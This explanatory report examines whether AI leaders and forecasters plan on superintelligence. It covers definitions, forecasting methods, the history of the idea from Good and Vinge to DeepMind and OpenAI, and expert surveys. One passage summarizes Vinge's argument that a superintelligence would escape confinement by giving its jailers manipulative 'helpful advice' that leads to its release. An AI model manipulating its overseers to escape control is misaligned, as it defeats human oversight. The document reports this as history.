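# How far technology leaders and forecasters treat superintelligence and posthuman outcomes as planning assumptions

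## What do superintelligence, singularity and posthuman mean, and when is a forecast a planning assumption?

Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some leaders of AI companies, a number of forecasters and a few officials expect it within years. A smaller group expects people to merge with machines or be replaced by them. Ten years ago most people would have considered all this speculation. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, many of the largest AI organizations now have human-level AI as a concrete target for the coming decade.

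People who hold these expectations may not act on them. A company may predict superintelligence every week and still run its business as if it had never considered the idea, while another that says little may have borrowed money it can repay only if the prediction comes true. Telling these cases apart requires care with terms, because a few of them are used for quite different futures, and with forecasts, because a date alone is not very informative.

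### Five terms that come apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, though writers differ on which work and which people. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter sets it at "most economically valuable work", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND. The review also lists a psychometric definition, which scores models across ten domains of human cognition and puts GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a much higher bar, requiring AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive work. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with the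 definition of AGI they had in mind and how much lead time they thought they had.

Definitions of superintelligence also differ in how much they require. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, requires the gap between the machine and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Genewein and colleagues require more of an ASI. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building an ASI to do the work.) A machine might meet the first definition and still be outperformed by a whole research field. Both definitions exclude systems like AlphaGo, which beats every human at one board game but does nothing else.

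Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, so that each advance helps produce the next. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Cunningham (2026) collected sixty years of definitions of this and related ideas. The most useful distinction among them comes from Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. In his "maximalist" version, an AI designs its own successor without help, while in his "prosaic" version, AI tools make the laboratories steadily more productive and the gains compound. Someone who announces that self-improvement has begun may mean either version, and the prosaic one doesn't require a superhuman machine.

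A technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine-driven progress is too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word this sense in a 1993 paper. Economists have since tried to define it numerically. William Nordhaus, in a 2021 paper that Cunningham quotes, defines the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

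Singularity also has a strict mathematical meaning, the point at which a growth formula gives infinity. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, because the quantity keeps doubling at regular intervals. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity rises. The simplest case is the equation dx/dt = kx², where x is the quantity, t is time and k is a constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next takes four, then two, then one, and the endless series of doublings fits into sixteen years, when the formula gives infinity. Real systems run into limits first, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions typically bend such curves into an S shape long before that date. They add that people now commonly use the word for any very rapid takeoff, including ordinary exponential growth.

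"Posthuman" is the loosest of the five terms. The philosopher Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, admits that the word often causes more confusion than clarity. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. This definition doesn't involve machines, but people debating AI usually fear or hope for something broader. Here, "posthuman outcome" means a future in which biological humans have merged with machines, given way to them as successors, or lost control to them.

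A person can consistently expect one of these outcomes without the others. Imagine a drug researcher who believes that by 2040 AI systems will outthink any research institute on earth. She also thinks that clinical trials will still take years, power stations will still be slow to build, and economic growth will reach perhaps 5 percent. She expects people to keep the bodies they have now and to go on writing the laws. She therefore expects superintelligence, but no singularity by Nordhaus's measure and no posthuman outcome. Genewein and colleagues warn that an ASI would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can count on it to cure ageing or upload human brains. Medicine that kept people vigorous to the age of 170 would produce posthumans in Bostrom's sense, even in a world without AGI.

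### A capability, its use, and a changed society

Two people who agree on a definition may still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability, deployment and transformation. A capability exists as soon as one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system, where outsiders may have trouble confirming it. Deployment comes when people use the capability in widely available products and ordinary work. Transformation starts when the effects show up at scale in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

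The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first installed electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the historical lag may be a poor guide. A sufficiently capable AI might even help with its own rollout. But the stages remain distinct, and confusing them leads people to argue when they don't actually disagree. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045, and both could be right.

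Which event matters depends on the decision. A government worried about AI-designed pathogens has to watch capabilities, since a single copy of a capable system in the wrong hands may be enough. A ministry planning school places can wait for the labor market to change. Writers who fear a loss of human control also consider the date after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the point of no return in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (November 2026). It could come well before any visible takeover, and before most workers notice anything unusual.

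### How to read a forecast with probabilities in it

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years and report a few points on that distribution, rather than naming a single year. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published such a forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI able to replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 (the median), and a 90% chance by 2085.

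Lifland gave automated coding a 10 percent chance of arriving before mid-2027, a 50 percent chance of arriving before mid-2032, and a 10 percent chance of taking until after 2085. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which holds 80 percent of the probability, extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it. Reporting only the 2032 median would omit this spread. A planner who worries about being caught unprepared should look first at the 10th percentile.

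The figures came partly from a computer model and partly from judgment. The group runs its model many times with different settings to produce a spread of dates. Lifland's runs had a median in late 2030. Lifland then pushed the median back by well over a year, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Such forecasts are organized opinion, which is better than disorganized opinion, but readers sometimes mistake them for measurements.

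A conditional forecast gives the chance of one thing if another is true. Lifland put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60 percent. Those three years start only when the coder exists, so forecasting superintelligence by a particular date also requires a forecast of when the coder will arrive. A 50 percent chance of the coder by mid-2032, multiplied by 60 percent, gives at least a 30 percent chance of superintelligence by mid-2035. This assumes that the time from the coder to superintelligence does not depend on when the coder arrives, although it may well.

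Conditions are also easy to miss when they appear in subordinate clauses. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can fully automate AI research, will likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They argued for such a slowdown in the same post. If governments or companies impose one and no such AI arrives in 2027, the forecast will not have failed, because its condition will not have been met.

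### Expecting something and planning on it

An organization may sincerely give superintelligence a 70 percent chance of arriving within five years, but that probability alone doesn't show whether the organization is planning on it. A method developed at RAND around the end of the Cold War, when the US Army could no longer plan for one likely future, comes much closer to showing this.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's plans or operations. An assumption is important, in this technical sense, if its negation would lead to significant changes in those plans. Two examples come from the U.S. Army's concept for future warfare. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to do so. This assumption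 was not important, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it had to fight a war alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work was important, because the concept would be in serious trouble if they didn't.

The example is a problem for inferring an organization's beliefs from its budget. The expectation was widely shared and preparations for it were expensive, but the plan did not depend on it.

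In his 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar replaces "important" with "load-bearing". From here on, "planning assumption" means a load-bearing assumption, one that a plan takes as true and without which the plan would change substantially. Dewar cares most about assumptions that are also vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could overturn them in the period the plan covers. His running example is a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the guest will come is always load-bearing, but it is vulnerable on a first date and fairly safe on a spouse's birthday.

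Dewar recommends signposts for vulnerable assumptions. These are events or thresholds showing that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner. Sarma and colleagues propose some for AI. Planners who assumed a slow arrival should reconsider if systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, as when the diner calls ahead to reserve the table. A hedging action prepares for the assumption's failure, as when a diner whose car has been acting up asks a neighbor in advance about borrowing another.

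Outsiders misread plans most often when the plans are hedges. Someone who arranges to borrow a neighbor's car may still be counting on their own to start. Similarly, a defense ministry can prepare for superintelligence as a contingency, without assuming that it will happen. Sarma and colleagues think governments should treat AGI this way, much as they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than the fastest forecasts allow, or if it collapses when the crucial events do not come in 2027.

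Planners may also rely on assumptions they have never noticed. Dewar recalls telling the head of planning at a manufacturing company in late 2000 that its plans appeared to assume an endless boom. The planner was surprised, then agreed. The market turned down before the company had time to do much about the assumption.

### Four kinds of evidence

Since organizations rarely publish their load-bearing assumptions, an outsider has to infer them, and some evidence is much better than the rest.

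A public statement is the weakest evidence that a forecast is a planning assumption. An executive who predicts superintelligence by 2030 loses little if the prediction is wrong and may attract investors and recruits in the meantime. A written target is stronger evidence, especially if it records a choice. Dewar and colleagues contrast two sentences that an army might write. A decision to stress offensive over defensive operations is evidence of the future the army expects, because a different future would have favored the other choice. A promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers is not, because no army sets out to produce bad ones. By that standard, a pledge to build superintelligence for the benefit of all is nearly worthless as evidence, while a dated research goal that takes staff away from a profitable product is informative.

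Spending money or signing a contract is even stronger evidence that a forecast is a planning assumption, because being wrong would now cost money. This evidence is still limited. The Army's spending on its alliances, for example, may be a hedge, or it may buy something useful whatever happens. The strongest evidence is a plan that fails if the predicted outcome doesn't occur. Such a plan can be identified by removing the prediction and checking which other parts no longer make sense.

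Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8 percent over five years to build a data center. It must repay about $2.5 billion a year. Companies running payroll, video and office software have signed leases that will bring in $3 billion a year after running costs. The owner also predicts publicly that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. The leases cover the loan payments whether or not it does, so superintelligence is not a planning assumption for this data center.

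Suppose a second owner has the same building and gives the same interviews, but has different tenants. Ordinary software brings in $1 billion, and in the spreadsheet the owner fills the gap with fees from an AI that will outperform whole research institutes. Without that AI, the owner defaults. This plan depends on superintelligence, and would even if the owner had never mentioned it in public. If the first owner, with the solid leases, also paid $50 million for an option on the field next door in case demand surged, that would be a hedge.

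Many cases will be harder than these. An owner's plan might work only if AI keeps improving until it can do much of the work of programmers and call-center staff. That is a demanding condition, but it falls far short of superintelligence, so a lender who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could reasonably finance the plan.

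## How did the idea pass from fiction and speculation into research laboratories?

The idea that machines might outthink people and then take charge is more than a century older than the companies now pursuing it. Scientists who had read novels gave the idea its first careful versions. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his view that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still switch the machine off. Turing also thought that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments.

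Turing ended that second sentence with a reference to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a people who destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them. Butler drew the idea from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After reading it, he published a newspaper article in 1863 that treated machines as an evolving species.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that matters most today is that a machine good enough to design a better one would set off an "explosion". It came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. Good (1959) described it in an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He said the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. The lecture came at least a year before the origin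 given by Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, which traces the idea to 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned simple visual patterns. Good thus presented the idea in an industrial laboratory a quarter of a century before the singularity became a theme of novels.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that people still quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention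 people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument works as far as the first improved machine. After that, it works only if the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them further. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress slows and may stop at machines that are better than people but that people can still understand.

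The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a person, because having children is easier. Good replied that for twice the money, the machine could probably be made ultraintelligent. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but he also expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes today's leading systems.

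Good did not claim to be the first to have the idea. He found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints this passage along with Good's note on the paper's origins. Good had presented the material to researchers at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in October 1962, and to engineers at a professional meeting the following January.

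A few years later Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), according to the mathematics history archive MacTutor. Good's influence on HAL, the film's murderous computer, is doubtful. In *What was HAL?*, Abrams (2017) examined Kubrick's archive and found that Kubrick alone seems to have written most of a 1966 screenplay draft about HAL. IBM supplied equipment and a design for an earlier version of the computer, which Kubrick rejected. Kubrick later worried whether IBM knew the story involved a psychotic computer. His assistant reported that the company had no objection as long as nobody associated its name with the equipment failure.

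In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film-makers borrowed from scientists and engineers. They did not borrow the idea of an intelligence explosion, since HAL never designs a better version of itself. The film made the idea of a machine that turns on its operators famous.

Good later became more pessimistic. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

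### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and wrote science fiction throughout, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. The idea of the singularity grew out of a practical difficulty in writing fiction, which is that authors cannot work out what a mind far better than their own would think. Early in Vinge's career, the editor John W. Campbell rejected a story about a superhumanly intelligent person, with a note saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

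Vinge later turned this difficulty into a claim about the real future. In an interview reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. He cited as evidence that fellow writers who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. In his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, travelers who have skipped the critical years find that humanity has vanished.

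Vinge (1993) then addressed a different audience in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored that March. The paper opens with the prediction that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent beings, or a large network might do so together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

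The first three routes depend on computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date largely on that trend. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years, so he named fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The dates are less certain than the curve. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window is nearly the same. But he also expected many false starts with the software, so that self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. That reasoning should have extended his window well past 2030. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more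 computing than most people believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

Vinge next added an analogy to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left the animals. Vinge thought people would then have to discard their old models of the world, perhaps within days.

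Vinge thought no one could prevent superintelligence. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He also expected confinement to fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would, over years of subjective time, come up with "helpful advice" that also led to its release. Engineers could build in rules like the laws that govern Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, but rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would then build a version without them.

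Vinge called a machine that only thinks fast weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight.

Vinge had hoped that the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, would be safer than building an AI. He recommended research on teams of people and computers playing chess together, on portable network access and on direct links to the nervous system. By the end of the discussion he was no longer confident, because amplifying individuals might create a sinister elite, and people have evolved tendencies toward deadly competition that a newly designed mind might lack. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors.

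Vinge's paper also describes what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate their complex design work. Dewar would call this a signpost, and few forecasters supply one. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but total computing power kept rising because chips could do many calculations in parallel. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk by Vinge called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", so he still treated the Singularity as a forecast that could fail.

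Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces today's extinction warnings to Vinge's *Omni* piece, but what Good told IBM in 1959 puts their origin about a generation earlier. Vinge added a name and a date for the event, and the claim that nobody can predict what comes after it.

### From a mailing list to the first investors

Stating the idea well was not enough to spread it. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote about machine intelligence in a long work of nonfiction, *Summa Technologiae*, around the time Good was finishing his paper. The book attracted little notice, according to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, and English readers had no full translation until 2014. Vinge's argument spread further because a small group of enthusiasts took it up, and some of them later met wealthy people.

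Many of them gathered on the email list of the Extropians, a mostly American movement that looked forward to long life and posthuman abilities. In September 1998 members spent two weeks debating the singularity with Vinge. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) is a selection of fifteen posts, with contributions from the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, the novelist Damien Broderick and a nineteen-year-old named Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his opening post, Finney asked whether humans could understand posthumans at all, the question behind Campbell's objection to Vinge's story.

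Nick Bostrom, who also posted to the list, put the subject into academic form. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written at the London School of Economics, Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence much as people still do, and explicitly included wisdom, social skills and scientific creativity among the abilities it would need. He started from the growth of computing power and made a case, with inputs readers could check, for expecting superintelligence by about 2033.

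Yudkowsky has written that he came across the idea as a teenager in one of Vinge's story collections. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to build a superintelligence and only later concentrated on the dangers. From 2006 the Institute held annual Singularity Summits, with support from the investor Peter Thiel and from Ray Kurzweil, whose books had brought the singularity to a mass readership. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), an academic chapter from the Institute on the intelligence explosion, opens with a quotation from Vinge.

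The Summits led to the first large investment. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Legg had finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, two years earlier. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit and met Thiel through it. Yudkowsky introduced them, and Thiel's venture firm invested about £1.4 million. Elon Musk also invested. He told CNBC in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on a technology that might be dangerous, and mentioned *The Terminator*.

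Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, credits the book with applying the rigor of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that science fiction authors had explored the subject before philosophers did. Musk recommended the book on Twitter, then gave $10 million for research on AI safety, of which $1.5 million went toward a center led by Bostrom.

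Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, recommended the book too, in a February 2015 blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an email to Musk that May, later disclosed in litigation, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. His case for starting a laboratory relied on the same reasoning Vinge had used to argue that the singularity was unavoidable.

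OpenAI opened in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, but it later said it had received under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. In a 2023 post on X, Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. His claim about DeepMind is hearsay, but he was a founder of OpenAI and could speak about that decision firsthand.

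Rich backers could afford to lose these early sums, so the investments are poor evidence that any backer's plans relied on superintelligence. DeepMind did depend on the belief that general intelligence was achievable, because in 2010 it had no product and little other reason to exist. Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, is harder to interpret. By then DeepMind had trained a program to play Atari games from the images on the screen, and a buyer could want that technique without expecting it to lead to superintelligence.

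Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that such ideas would have stayed on the fringe if they had not appealed to powerful executives. The funding history supports this account of how the ideas spread. Because sound ideas also need patrons, that history does not show whether the forecast is correct.

### What leaders took from novels and films

Several heads of AI companies name the fiction that influenced them, though they have mostly borrowed words from it. Musk named two of SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in *The Player of Games*, one of Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a society that superintelligent machines run largely for people's comfort. At a conference in 2016, he used Banks's term "neural lace" for an electronic layer in the brain that would help people keep up with AI. That same year he co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants.

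Banks supplied the term and perhaps some of the ambition, but the device also has other origins. In his 1993 paper, Vinge cites engineers who were already connecting nerves to silicon, and estimates that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick from menus. He also calls direct links to the brain a long-time dream of science fiction, giving a 1962 story by Poul Anderson as an example. In this case the fiction came before the engineering, but it could not provide a method for making such links.

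The film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, came closer to shaping a product. In 2023 Altman called it prophetic about how people would interact with AI. On the day in May 2024 when OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT, he posted the word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices the film's AI, then said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. OpenAI withdrew one of ChatGPT's voices but maintained that it belonged to another actor and was not an imitation. The film probably influenced how OpenAI presented the product, and possibly how the product sounded, but it did not influence the underlying model. The launch also did not draw on the film's ending, in which the AI outgrows people and leaves.

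Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also discusses *The Player of Games* in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but only to illustrate a point about values. He warns in the same essay that a science fiction tone makes people take the subject less seriously.

Technology leaders still use Vinge's black hole metaphor. Klainerman quotes Musk as saying in February 2025 that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity, and Altman as saying a few months later that humanity was already past it. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing returns. Klainerman objects that systems which improve their own code or training still work toward objectives that people set, and are nowhere near a self-sustaining explosion. The metaphor can't settle that dispute because it provides no way to measure whether humanity has crossed the boundary.

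Novelists have also borrowed ideas. In Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996), a character looks forward to controlling the singularity, a term MacLeod could take from Vinge. Fiction has the better claim to have come first with the general idea of thinking machines. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* recalls Fredric Brown's one-page story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers connect all the giant computers in the universe. Brown wrote it nearly forty years before Vinge listed a network that wakes up among his four routes to superhuman intelligence. It is less clear whether fiction came first with the intelligence explosion. Good's remark about science fiction implies that writers already had a similar idea, but his version was the one that reached the laboratories.

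### The metaverse as a comparison

Neal Stephenson coined the word "metaverse" in his 1992 novel *Snow Crash* for a shared virtual world that people enter through goggles. The novel influenced engineers, including Michael Abrash, a programmer who wrote in 2012 that his own path had begun with reading it and who later became chief scientist of the headset maker Oculus. Facebook bought Oculus in 2014 and renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Stephenson said the next day that his only connection to the company's plans was having coined the term.

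*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) classes both the metaverse and AGI as "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that borrow the authority of science and steer investment. Meta spent heavily on the metaverse through Reality Labs, its headset and smart-glasses division. The division reported operating losses of more than $75 billion from 2021 through 2025, though these include some spending on glasses and general research. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff and closed several of its game studios.

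Meta named itself after the metaverse, an idea from a novel, and spent tens of billions of dollars on it without depending on its success. Advertising paid for the losses, and Meta remained highly profitable when its virtual world attracted fewer users than it had hoped. The metaverse was a planning assumption for much of Reality Labs, but an expensive bet for the company as a whole.

The comparison between the metaverse and AI has limits. Meta could build a virtual world, but it was unclear whether people would want to spend time in it. Few investors doubt that superintelligence would have customers; they are uncertain whether and when anyone can build it. AI companies have also attracted more than a billion users already, which the metaverse never did. Meta itself has changed goals, setting up a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, while Reality Labs was still losing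 more than $4 billion a quarter.

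## When do experts and forecasting crowds expect human-level AI?

Good, Vinge and Bostrom each worked out a date for superhuman machines largely on their own. Researchers have since asked panels and crowds, some with thousands of members, when they expect human-level AI. The dates these groups give for a 50% chance range from 2030 to 2116. Disagreement about the future of AI explains part of this range, but so do the wording of the questions and who chose to answer them.

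### The largest survey of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first round, which 352 researchers answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Their answers date from October 2023, two years before the paper was published and less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

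Grace's team defined human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to estimate when each would be feasible, not when it would be adopted, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

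| Year with a 50 percent chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. Forecasts for nearer milestones were steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved earlier by an average of one year, though 11 of them moved later. The 2023 respondents gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

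AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* on October 31, 2025, that the results were "coming soon", and that post was still the newest on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026. The 2047 date is therefore the survey's most recent published estimate, and it is three years old. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers-advice nonprofit, suggests that the same researchers would probably have given earlier dates by 2025. That guess is reasonable, but nobody has published the numbers to confirm it.

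### How three answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them named the number of years until the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50 years, for FAOL). Grace and her colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, rising from zero toward 100 percent, and averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability on respondent i's curve that the milestone arrives by year t, the combined forecast from n respondents is

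F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50 percent.

The curve-fitting is crude but has little effect on the combined forecast. The team used gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so cannot always match a respondent's three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that one respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. When Adamczewski substituted curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

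The averaging matters much more, because researchers who are all unsure can produce the same average as confident researchers who disagree. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 50 and 5 percent, the average is 50 percent, just as it would be if all three had said 50.

A confident minority can also raise the average forecast for early dates. If eight researchers in ten give FAOL a 1 percent chance by 2040 and the other two give it 90 percent, the average is almost 19 percent, although most of them think it nearly impossible. The real answers for 2040 were lopsided in this way. For 2080 and 2100, they formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 100 percent.

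Adamczewski instead tried taking the median respondent's probability in each year, and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers. This gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The original method, applied to HLMI alone, gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 respectively. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but the 17-year difference in the date for a 20 percent chance matters to planners who rely on the early part of the distribution. The pooled curve also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. The middle half put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 percent.

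Nobody averages the forecast years directly, because a few respondents gave numbers so large that the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) is about 784,000 years.

### Why the wording moves the date

Respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability expected it much sooner than those asked how likely it was within a given number of years. The first group's combined forecast reached an even chance in 17 years (2040) and the second's in 34 (2057). The published estimate of 2047 combines the two. In the raw answers, the median respondent to the first question expected a 50 percent chance in 20 years, while the median respondent to the second gave a 30 percent chance within the same period. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer was an even chance in 70 years under one wording and a 10 percent chance within 50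 years under the other.

Nobody has established the cause, but the tasks differ. People asked to name the year by which an event has a 90 percent chance of happening must assume that it very probably will happen, while those asked for the chance within ten years can answer zero, as at least half of those given the FAOL version did. The effect appeared in all three rounds. It can also be far larger than a factor of two. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two ways of asking.

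The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is odder. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Yet in every round, the forecast for FAOL has been more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI. Respondents were instructed to ignore adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some delay. 80,000 Hours wonders whether respondents pictured humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or just didn't think the question through.

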